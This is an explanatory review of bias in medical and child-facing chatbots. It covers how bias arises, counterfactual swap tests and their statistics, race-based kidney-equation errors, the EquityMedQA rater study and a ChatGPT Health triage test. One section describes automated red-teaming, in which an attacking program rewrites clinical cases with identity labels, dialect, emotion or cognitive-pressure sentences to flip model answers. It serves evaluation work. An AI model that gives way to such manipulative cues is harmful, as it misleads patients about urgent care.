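# Bias in language models that talk with children and patients: how it arises and how it is measured

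## What bias in a chatbot means, where it comes from and how it is tested

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. One model serves millions of people, and its replies depend on how each message is worded, including any sign of who wrote it. Researchers who study bias in chatbots examine whether some people get worse replies than others for no good reason, or replies that demean them. Patients and children deserve particular attention because many of them now use chatbots and they have difficulty telling a good answer from a poor one.

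### Who asks, and what they can check

KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of American adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information within the past year. In a later poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Among people who had used AI tools for health information, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider, so in some cases no doctor will see the answer.

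The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of American 9-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, as have 73% of 13-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

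*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) points out that patients lack the years of training against which a doctor can check a confident but wrong answer. In KFF's later poll, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Monthly users were more confident than others (69% against 51%), but the poll did not test whether their confidence was justified. In a commentary, *Patient use of AI chatbots*, Hutnyan (2026) argues that the problem is most serious for patients with cognitive difficulties, little health knowledge, poor access to care or an acute illness.

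The evidence on children is older and thinner. Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, surveyed 49 children and parents from eight countries in connection with a workshop on programming Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The children found these assistants warmer and more dependable than the parents did, and both groups trusted them more than friends or parents to give correct information. But the participants were volunteers, the children were about 14 on average, and Alexa was then much simpler than current chatbots, so the study is only weak evidence of how a seven-year-old would respond to a talking toy.

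Bias is harder to notice than error, even for an expert, because it appears only when answers to different people are compared. A mother whose chatbot advises her to wait until morning doesn't see the advice it gave another mother whose child had the same fever.

### What counts as bias

Bias is a systematic difference in a chatbot's answers that the user's need does not justify. A single odd reply does not count, because language models vary their wording from one run to the next. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) uses a wider definition that includes factual distortions and political slant. The narrower definition is useful because a tester can apply it by keeping the need the same, changing who the user is, and checking whether the answer changes.

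The word "justify" is the difficult part of the definition. Sickle cell disease is more common among people of African descent, so a chatbot that raises it earlier with a Black patient who has anaemia and bouts of pain is using relevant information. A seven-year-old needs simpler words than a medical student, and a child's dose of a medicine often depends on body weight. These adaptations are justified, and a chatbot that did not make them would serve people worse.

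Much of the research on fairness doesn't make this distinction. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions for fairness in language models and found that 32 count any difference between groups as a fault, so a model that ignored race and sex would score perfectly on them. Half of their own 16,000 questions call for different answers for different groups, and half call for the same answer. In one, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must choose which item the shop may legally forbid a job applicant to wear. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because US law requires the employer to accommodate a hijab.

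Their main score, DiffAware, uses only the questions where a difference is correct. If A is the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong one and C the number that see no difference, then

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C).

Random guessing gives a score of one third. A model could score 1 by drawing distinctions everywhere, so a second score, CtxtAware, measures whether it draws them only where they belong.

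Telling bias apart from suitable adaptation sometimes takes judgement. Shorter words help a seven-year-old, but using them for an adult because of a foreign surname relies on an assumption about that adult's English. If the shorter answer also leaves out the warning signs that mean the adult should go to hospital, the adult loses important information.

That last loss is an allocational harm, which is harm from unequal quality of advice, help or information. It would also be an allocational harm if the chatbot sent only one of the two mothers with feverish children to hospital. Representational harm comes from demeaning, stereotyping or leaving out a group. A homework chatbot does this kind of harm if its arithmetic problems always have boys building rockets and girls baking cakes, even if it explains the sums equally well to every pupil.

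### How bias can arise

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of web pages, books and forum posts. It tends to learn the associations in that text. If web pages mention a disease mostly alongside one ethnic group, the model can link the two whether or not the disease is more common in that group.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) tested this idea by measuring how strongly text collections that developers often use associate particular diseases with race and gender, then comparing those associations with the output of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and with actual disease rates in the United States. This comparison can show that a model's output resembles the text but not that the text caused it, because developers rarely disclose what a commercial model was trained on. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes closer to an experiment, since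 its researchers knew the training text. They compared how readily models trained on different collections, one of them 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of health-related text, prescribed opioids to different patients. The models trained on health text over-prescribed for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients and under-prescribed for elderly ones, while models trained on general web text did not show this pattern. So the choice of text matters, and training on medical text does not eliminate bias. However, the models also differed in design, and the researchers described the resulting patterns as often unpredictable, so any link between particular passages and particular biases remains conjecture.

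Text can also be missing. Medicine has long studied children less than adults. *PediatricsMQA* (Bahaj, Fadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that, for conditions in which children carried nearly 60% of the disease burden, about 12% of drug trials focused on children. *What About the Children?* (Bahaj, Chetouani and Ghogho, 2025) found that children are also under-represented in the question sets researchers use to score medical models, and introduced a paediatric set of 831 questions. Rajkomar and colleagues later found that, of 18,707 consumer health questions in six public test sets, 6.4% concerned children and 89% fitted a generic adult.

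A question set is used to test models, though, and they learn from other text. If the test has few paediatric questions, a developer could release a model that handles children badly and never find out. The shortage of questions does not show that the model handles them badly, and Rajkomar and colleagues do not claim that it does. In their view, there is no evidence either way.

*PediatricsMQA*, the larger follow-up to the 831 questions, offers some equivocal evidence on performance. The table shows the share of text questions that two of the stronger models it tested answered correctly, beside their scores on two general collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA.

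| Model | Paediatric questions | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 79.8% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.6% | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Both models scored seven or eight points lower on the paediatric questions than on MedQA, but no more than two points lower than on MedMCQA. The paediatric questions may simply be harder than those in MedQA, and separating the effect of difficulty from that of neglect would require questions matched for difficulty. Accuracy on the text questions also did not steadily rise or fall with age from newborns to adolescents. Both models have long been superseded. It is reasonable to suspect that thin data on children leads to worse answers for them, but this has not been proven.

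Dialect is a case of scarcity where researchers have followed the chain further. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used pairs of reasoning problems with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Models did worse on the latter. An obvious suspect was the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it: "building" may pass through whole while "buildin'" breaks into three pieces. Yang therefore made nine models read everything letter by letter. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, which is what chance would produce, so the way the text is cut at the moment of reading cannot be the whole explanation. (The models had still learned from text cut in the usual way, and this experiment could not undo that.)

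Yang then examined the training process. Each training document shifts a model's internal numbers in some direction, and two documents with the same content should shift them in similar directions. However, the shifts from the standard and dialect versions of one problem differed more in direction than those from two unrelated documents in standard English. The performance gap and this difference in training signals were both measured, but the causal link between them is an inference, though a natural one.

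Post-training is the next stage, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer the raters would choose, and developers adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. If the raters or the reward model score a way of speaking lower, the assistant may learn the same bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found biases against African American English in a range of reward models. It also found little text in that variety in the public data behind these models, but offers this only as a plausible cause. Yang's results on reward models are mixed. Single words found only in African American English scored higher than words found only in standard English, while whole passages scored lower on some tasks and with some models. The evidence shows bias in reward models, but not how much of it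 reaches the finished chatbot or whether raters' preferences also explain worse answers to people with less schooling.

After training, a model's guesses about who is writing are a further source of bias in conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 artificial conversations to study these guesses. In each, a user asks for six rounds of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing friends. Some conversations used topics that fitted a stereotype, such as clothing design, which is associated with women. Three small open models inferred the user's gender or race from such topics, and all three sometimes inferred a gender that contradicted the one the user had stated at the start. The researchers examined the models' internal states as well as their answers. The paper demonstrates the guessing well for these models but relies on earlier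 work for the consequences of the guessing, including a finding that users whom a model took for men received longer and more detailed answers than women.

Commercial chatbots have features that these experiments left out. Many store details from past conversations, and most run with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message. A stored note that a user left school at 15 reaches the model just as if the user had typed it again, so it could change an answer in the same way. How often this makes answers worse is less clear. Ferrara argues that product design and company policy are among the causes of bias but does not measure their effects, and Neplenbroek and colleagues ran their models without a system prompt.

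### The counterfactual test

Most of the evidence on bias comes from counterfactual tests, in which a tester gives a model the same input twice with one personal attribute changed and compares the answers. The input is usually a vignette, a short written description of a patient or pupil. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) adapted US medical licensing questions by inserting a name or a word such as "Black" or "bisexual", and changing the gendered words to match.

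Suppose a tester writes 200 vignettes about stomach pain and makes two versions of each, one with "a high-income patient" and one with "a low-income patient". The model has to say whether the patient should go to an emergency department. Income has no bearing on how urgent the pain is, so the answers ought to agree. Imagine these results:

| | Low-income version: go | Low-income version: don't go |
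|---|---|---|
| **High-income version: go** | 130 | 20 |
| **High-income version: don't go** | 8 | 42 |

The model sent the high-income patient to hospital 150 times and the low-income patient 138 times, a gap of 12 in 200, or 6 percentage points. The flip rate, the share of answers that change when the attribute changes, is higher: 20 + 8 = 28 of 200, or 14%. If the flips had split 14 and 14, the flip rate would still be 14% but there would be no gap, which would point to an unstable model more than a biased one. Some answers also change when the same prompt is run twice (the noise floor), so a flip rate alone is weak evidence of bias.

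Another 200 vignettes would give a somewhat different gap. A confidence interval gives a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For paired answers like these, the standard error of the gap is √(28 − 12²/200) / 200, or about 0.026. The 95% interval is therefore 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.026, or about 1 to 11 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but could be trivial. Fewer cases make the range wider. KFF's later poll has a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points for all 2,480 adults but 6 points for its 435 Black respondents. Breaking down a chatbot test's results by group reduces precision in the same way.

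If income made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if this probability is under 5%. But a tester who tries 20 attributes at that threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and no bias exists. Holm's method, which Yang uses, corrects for this by setting stricter thresholds. It ranks the results from least to most likely under chance. With 20 comparisons, the first result's probability must be below 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next below 5%/19, and so on until one fails. The income result, at 3.6%, would not be significant after this correction.

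Even a result that survives is evidence only about the questions in the test. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) warns that such findings may not generalise, and notes that most medical test questions come from exams and research papers and are unlike what patients ask. The study instead generates patient-style questions and controls the disorder, the symptoms and the patient's background.

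How the tester signals the attribute also matters. An explicit cue states it outright, as in "a low-income patient". This makes for a clean comparison, but few people describe themselves to a chatbot that way. An implicit cue is an indirect sign, such as a name, a dialect or a way of writing. It is more realistic but harder to interpret, since a first name can suggest age, class and religion as well as race, and a change of dialect alters the wording of the question. To check for this last problem, Yang used a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Standard English sentences and their rule-based dialect versions scored above 0.98, and tweets in African American English and their standard rewrites scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

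The choice of wording can also inflate a result. In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1, the least biased of the five models they tested, answered licensing-exam questions over 10 percentage points more accurately when the patient belonged to a privileged group. Their method generates adversarial descriptions, which are designed to bring out errors. The gap is therefore evidence that background details can mislead a model about medicine, but it is not a good measure of how often ordinary details do.

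Warranted adaptation also complicates swap tests, because they count every change in the answer as a fault. *DiversityMedQA* (2024) used GPT-4 to filter out questions whose answer depends on the patient's sex or ethnicity, such as those about pregnancy. The team had no medical professionals to check the filter, and its researchers acknowledge that some unsuitable questions may remain. Swap tests largely fail for age, because changing a 40-year-old patient to a four-year-old often changes the correct answer. This is one reason bias against children is so hard to measure.

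Exam questions come with an answer key, but real advice is free text that somebody has to judge. Human raters, ideally clinicians or teachers, are slow and expensive and do not always agree. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores thousands of another model's answers. However, the judge may share the bias being tested for. *Rejected Dialects* found bias in reward models, which also score model answers.

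A careful study checks a model's judgments against people's. Rajkomar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort their health questions into categories, a simpler task than grading advice, and compared its labels with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on about 5,000 questions. The two models agreed on 90% of labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. Because both models could make the same mistake, two physicians reviewed 80 of the questions and found the labels reasonable 97% of the time.

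Counterfactual tests measure only differences between answers, so a chatbot that repeats the same false claim about Black patients to every user will pass. Better scoring cannot fix this. To catch the error, someone who knows the medicine has to write the question and read the reply.

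## Race-based medical claims and the expert-written tests that look for them

Some false claims about race appeared in medical textbooks and formulas for decades, and a language model can learn them from these sources. Physicians can test for these claims by writing questions they know the answers to. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* with four commercial chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Four physicians wrote nine questions. Some asked about formulas that medicine has abandoned, and others drew on a 2016 study of false beliefs among medical students and junior doctors, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin. The researchers asked each model every question five times. Two physicians read all 45 answers from each model and consulted a third when they disagreed.

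All four models described differences in skin thickness that do not exist and made race-based errors about kidney function and lung capacity. They did better on cruder claims, and none said that white people have larger brains. On pain thresholds, GPT-4 was right in all five runs, while Claude claimed in some runs that Black patients differ biologically.

Answers to the same question varied, so five runs is a small sample. If a model repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers, there is a 59% chance that the claim won't appear in any of the five runs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

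### How race entered the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, also included race. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that Black participants in the underlying study had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same GFR. The equation's developers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass and raised the estimate for all Black patients. An updated equation in 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

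The mistake was to turn an average among one study's participants into a biological rule for everyone whose record said "Black", whatever their build or ancestry. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes the muscle-mass claim as a misconception without evidence, and later research found that estimates using the multiplier were inaccurate for Black patients. If a patient's creatinine, age and sex gave an estimate of 18, the 2009 equation raised it to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 for a Black patient. In the United States, patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20, so the same blood test result could put a Black patient further back in the queue. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) recounts that a consensus statement in 2021 recommended equations without race.

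By then the multiplier had been in the medical literature for two decades. Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models learned it from this older text, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check this without the training data. The chatbots gave the race-based kidney formula whether or not the question mentioned race, so a counterfactual test that only swapped "Black" for "white" could have missed it.

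Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how large a race adjustment the models make. They invented 20,000 patients who differed in age, sex, creatinine and race, asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR, and fitted the usual kidney equation to the answers. A race multiplier of 1 would mean no adjustment. GPT-4's was 1.153, very close to the abandoned multiplier of 1.159, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.227, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.008. All three models are now old, but Gemini's result shows that the error was already avoidable.

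### EquityMedQA and its raters

Nine questions cover very little of medicine. Google researchers built a much larger collection, EquityMedQA, and used it to test Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medical questions. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, describe seven sets of adversarial questions:

| Subject of the set | Size | How the researchers made it |
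|---|---|---|
| Biased premises | 182 | Wrote queries by hand, many with typing errors or offensive assumptions |
| US health inequalities | 300 | Wrote well-meant questions that could still draw a harmful answer |
| Known failures, by hand | 150 | Studied 121 Med-PaLM 2 answers that a physician had flagged, then wrote questions aimed at the same faults |
| Known failures, by machine | 3,558 | Had Med-PaLM 2 rework the questions behind those 121 answers |
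| Tropical diseases | 106 | Invented 52 patients, each with a different disease |
| Counterfactual pairs, by hand | 123 pairs | Changed race, sex, place or another detail in eight templates |
| Counterfactual pairs, by machine | 200 pairs | Had Med-PaLM 2 vary 20 templates |

A good answer to some of these questions takes race into account. In one, a Black patient in intensive care is increasingly short of breath, but the oxygen monitor still shows 98%. These monitors can read too high on darker skin, so a model that ignored the patient's race would miss a likely explanation.

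Raters used three schemes. For a single answer, they chose between significant bias, minor bias and none, and marked the kinds of bias they saw, such as stereotyping, inaccuracy for some groups, leaving a biased premise unchallenged, and ignoring social causes of ill health. For two answers to the same question, they picked the more biased one or called a tie. For a counterfactual pair, they first decided whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ, then whether the actual answers showed bias. The first step keeps raters from treating every difference as bias, but it is hard to do consistently. Agreement on this step, measured by Randolph's kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's, was 0.47 among physicians and 0.26 among health equity experts.

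The 282 raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts (five of them also medically trained) and 262 American consumers with no professional training in either field. The equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA's adversarial questions, which were meant to bring out bias, compared with 3.0% of the answers to ordinary health questions of the kind people type into a search engine. The physicians' overall rate on EquityMedQA was similar, at 14.1%.

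All three groups also rated answers to a mixed set of 240 questions, 140 of them ordinary and 100 adversarial. Here they differed widely:

| Raters | Share of all ratings that reported bias | Share of answers that a majority of raters called biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 2% |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8% |
| Consumers | 43% | 21% |

Among consumers, those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and those aged 65 or over in 22%. Black consumers reported it more often than white consumers (59% compared with 37%). Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the consumer figures may be high because consumers notice things from experience that professionals overlook, or because they tick "bias" to be safe when they cannot judge the medicine. The data do not show which explanation is right. Some raters may also have marked poor answers as biased because the form asked about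 no other kind of fault.

The gap between the two columns arises because raters in the same group often flagged different answers. Any two physicians gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, which sounds high. But physicians flagged only 7.8% of answers, and two people flagging 7.8% at random would agree 0.922² + 0.078² = 85.6% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 at most, corrects for this:

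α = (0.869 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856) ≈ 0.09.

Agreement among the equity experts was 0.12, and among the consumers it was 0.02. When raters agree this little, one person's rating of an answer is weak evidence, and for most of EquityMedQA only one person from each professional group rated each answer.

Raters also missed errors the researchers already knew about. When Med-PaLM 2 answered the nine questions from Omiye and colleagues, it repeated the false claim about skin thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney calculators with the race multiplier over the newer ones. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their procedure may under-report bias and mention fatigue as a possible cause. Half of the physicians' ratings took about a minute or less. The physicians in the 2023 study had an easier job because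 they were checking for particular claims they knew to be false.

When raters compared two answers to the same question, they mostly rated them as tied. When they did have a preference, they favored Med-PaLM 2 more often than its predecessor, Med-PaLM. On ordinary health questions, they also favored Med-PaLM 2's answers more often than those written by physicians. A biased answer from a chatbot therefore doesn't prove that a doctor would have given the patient a fairer one.

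### Automated attacks

*FairMedQA* (2025), another version of the exam-question study by Xiao and colleagues, criticizes EquityMedQA for, among other things, the cost of expert raters, and instead uses questions with fixed answers that a computer can mark. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, also automated the search for weaknesses, using a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

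Their bias set has 415 multiple-choice cases, on subjects such as chest pain, maternity care and psychiatry. Three clinicians wrote 111 of them. Physicians selected the other 304 from an earlier public collection as the cases most likely to expose unequal treatment. Each case has a clinical note, the patient's own account and a question, for example about how urgently the patient needs care. The model answers five times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. An attacking program built on language models then uses the case and the reference answer to choose the change to the case most likely to produce a different answer. The model answers the changed case five times, and the researchers count the result as bias if the most common answer differs from the reference.

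The 15 models tested included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The most recent dated version was from June 2025, so the results are for models at least a generation old.

| What the program changed | Cases in which the answer changed | Does it concern a demographic group? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: one of 16 labels, such as "Black patient" or "very low income patient" | 24.0% | Yes |
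| Wording: African American English, limited English, Spanish, Chinese, slang, extreme politeness or rudeness | 23.9% | In part |
| Emotion: anger, anxiety, optimism and so on | 24.1% | No |
| Cognitive pressure: a sentence invoking, say, a senior doctor's opinion or a recent memorable case | 81.1% | No |

On average, at least one of the four attacks changed the answer in 87% of cases. Cognitive pressure alone changed it in 81%, and the other three attacks together added only about six percentage points. Pan and colleagues attribute the 81% to "cognitive or demographic cues" in their discussion, but to cognitive pressure alone in their results. Cognitive pressure, such as a senior doctor's mistaken opinion, could mislead a model about any patient. Giving way to it is unsafe, but it is not the same as treating Black patients differently from white ones.

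The 24.0% figure bears most directly on demographic bias, but it covers all 16 labels and does not show which groups got worse advice. Some of the changes may be sensible, since a doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital but send home someone with a bed to rest in. Pan and colleagues describe the cases as ambiguous, without an agreed correct answer, so a model may have moved from one defensible option to another. But taking the most common of five answers reduces the chance that random variation produced the change.

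### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

A red-teaming exercise treats any harmful answer as a finding. This standard suits a developer, who doesn't need to know how many patients have asked about kidney function to correct a chatbot that recommends the old race-adjusted equation for it. A hospital deciding whether to offer that chatbot to patients needs to know how often its answers will mislead them, which depends on what patients ask as well as on how the model answers.

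Equity experts rated 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA questions as biased, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary questions. If 1% of patients' questions were like those in EquityMedQA and the rest were like the ordinary ones, the overall rate of biased answers would be about 3.1%. If 20% were like EquityMedQA, it would be 4.9%. The study doesn't indicate which mix is closer to real use. The 12.6% rate is also specific to Med-PaLM 2, because the researchers aimed many of the EquityMedQA questions at that model's known faults.

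The attacks of Pan and colleagues are even less suited to estimating how often models fail in practice. Clinicians selected cases likely to show inequity, and a program then used the model's first answer to select the change most likely to make it fail. Real patients' race and spelling are not selected this way. An appendix to a preprint of the study, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), distinguishes a model's capacity to fail from the plausibility of each attack. Some attacks imitate likely events, such as data-entry mistakes, while others are much less realistic.

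Counting published studies doesn't show how often patients get biased advice either. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, report that 22 of the 24 studies they reviewed found bias, but their summary table lists four with no significant bias or very little. They also warn that researchers publish negative results less often. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies and found none that directly assessed bias in models once they were in use. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations. They would also need several experts to read each one, because the raters of Med-PaLM 2 agreed so little.

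## Advice on urgency and risk: ChatGPT Health and tests with child patients

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A chatbot does this whenever it tells a user to go to hospital now or to wait for an appointment. Under-triage, which is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs, can delay treatment that would save a life. Over-triage, which is advice to seek more urgent care than the case needs, mainly wastes time and money. Bias is easier to measure in triage than in open-ended advice because the answers fall on a short scale, so a tester can count how often a patient's race or income changes the answer.

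### One thousand emergency cases

Omar, who led the earlier review of 24 studies, also ran the largest of these tests. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, diagnostic tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, or about six per model for each version of a case. The researchers compared the recommendations with physicians' judgments and with each model's answer to the same case without a sociodemographic label, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

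The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Patients with some LGBTQIA+ labels received recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. A later summary, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, says they received them six to seven times as often as other groups. That is a different claim, because a model that recommends too many assessments for everyone could far exceed the clinical standard without treating groups very differently.

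Poorer patients got fewer tests for the same symptoms, which is the clearest case of worse service. More urgent care for Black or homeless patients is harder to judge, because it could protect someone whom a hospital would otherwise neglect, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks. Sending a gay man with stomach pain for a psychiatric assessment because he is gay is poor care and demeaning.

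A large number of outputs makes small differences statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that many patients would get different advice. According to Mount Sinai, the models changed their decisions "occasionally".

Other tests of emergency triage disagree about race. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on all 12 combinations of two sexes and six racial groups. This can expose a bias against Black women, for example, that separate averages for women and Black patients would hide, and later papers cite the study as evidence of such combined gaps. But an overview in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also describes an audit that used patients' actual outcomes to judge which changes in priority were harmful. The audit found harmful changes from homelessness, psychiatric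 history, frequent visits, age and substance use, but not from race, language or insurance.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through its ordinary web page two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). At the time, the feature ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

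The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians rated the urgency of these 60 vignettes on four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels.

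Each vignette had 16 variants, one for every combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance, and whether the message contained a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. The 60 vignettes gave 960 prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt once.

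ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). The result for race was much less clear. The under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients (19 of 112 responses) and 14.3% for white patients (16 of 112).

One vignette accounts for this difference. It describes a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and nauseous and whose laboratory results show diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. This complication is always an emergency. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the eight variants with a white patient and four of the eight with a Black patient.

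| Clear-cut cases that needed care within 48 hours or at once | White patients under-triaged | Black patients under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All other vignettes | 15 of 104 | 15 of 104 |
| Total | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 |

The difference between 12.5% and 50% could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if race made no difference and the five under-triaged answers fell at random among the 16 variants. There are 4,368 ways to choose five variants out of 16, and in 1,232 of them the split between the races is at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction. The probability is therefore about 0.28. Anyone who looks through 60 vignettes for uneven splits will find some by chance.

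With three times as many runs and the same proportions (3 of 24 and 12 of 24), the probability would have fallen to about 0.01. That would be good evidence of a racial difference on this vignette, though not of a general one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.96 for under-triage across all cases. The odds are the number of under-triaged answers divided by the number of other answers, and a ratio of 1 would mean equal odds for Black and white patients. The raw totals give (19/93) / (16/96), or only about 1.2. The published ratio is higher because it comes from a model that compares variants of the same vignette. Vignettes that ChatGPT Health nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong provide little information about the effect of race in this comparison, so the result depends mostly on the few vignettes with mixed answers.

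The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, which corresponds to a range from about 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients than for white patients to about 14 points more. The lower end would be a bias against white patients, and the upper end would be a serious danger to Black patients. The result therefore establishes neither bias nor fairness, because the interval includes both no difference and a large one.

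The underlying problem is low statistical power. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. If ChatGPT Health really under-triaged 24% of Black patients and 14% of white patients, a simple comparison of 112 responses per group would reach statistical significance a little under half the time, and correcting for the study's eight tests would lower that rate. Detecting a gap of 2.7 percentage points four times out of five would require roughly 2,800 independent responses per group.

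The design had enough statistical power to detect large effects. In cases where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, a misleading remark raised the number of changed recommendations from 8 of 240 to 32 of 240. A banner with a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results.

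Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge in their results that the intervals are too wide for definitive conclusions about equity. In their discussion, they nevertheless credit ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" and suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards. The figures do not support that description. They also do not contradict the findings of Omar and colleagues, who tested many more labels, including homelessness and sexual orientation.

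### Criticism and a retest

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee noted that the emergencies covered only two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis, and that most of the failures involved asthma. The same referee argued that 960 responses overstated the size of the test, because most variations didn't affect the answer. Another objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers type. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of details such as race, and that messier questions would probably make performance worse. They also added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses.

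OpenAI objected to the study's format, in which ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels in response to a single message. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions (*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026).

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they gave the 60 published vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words, and a physician checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency.

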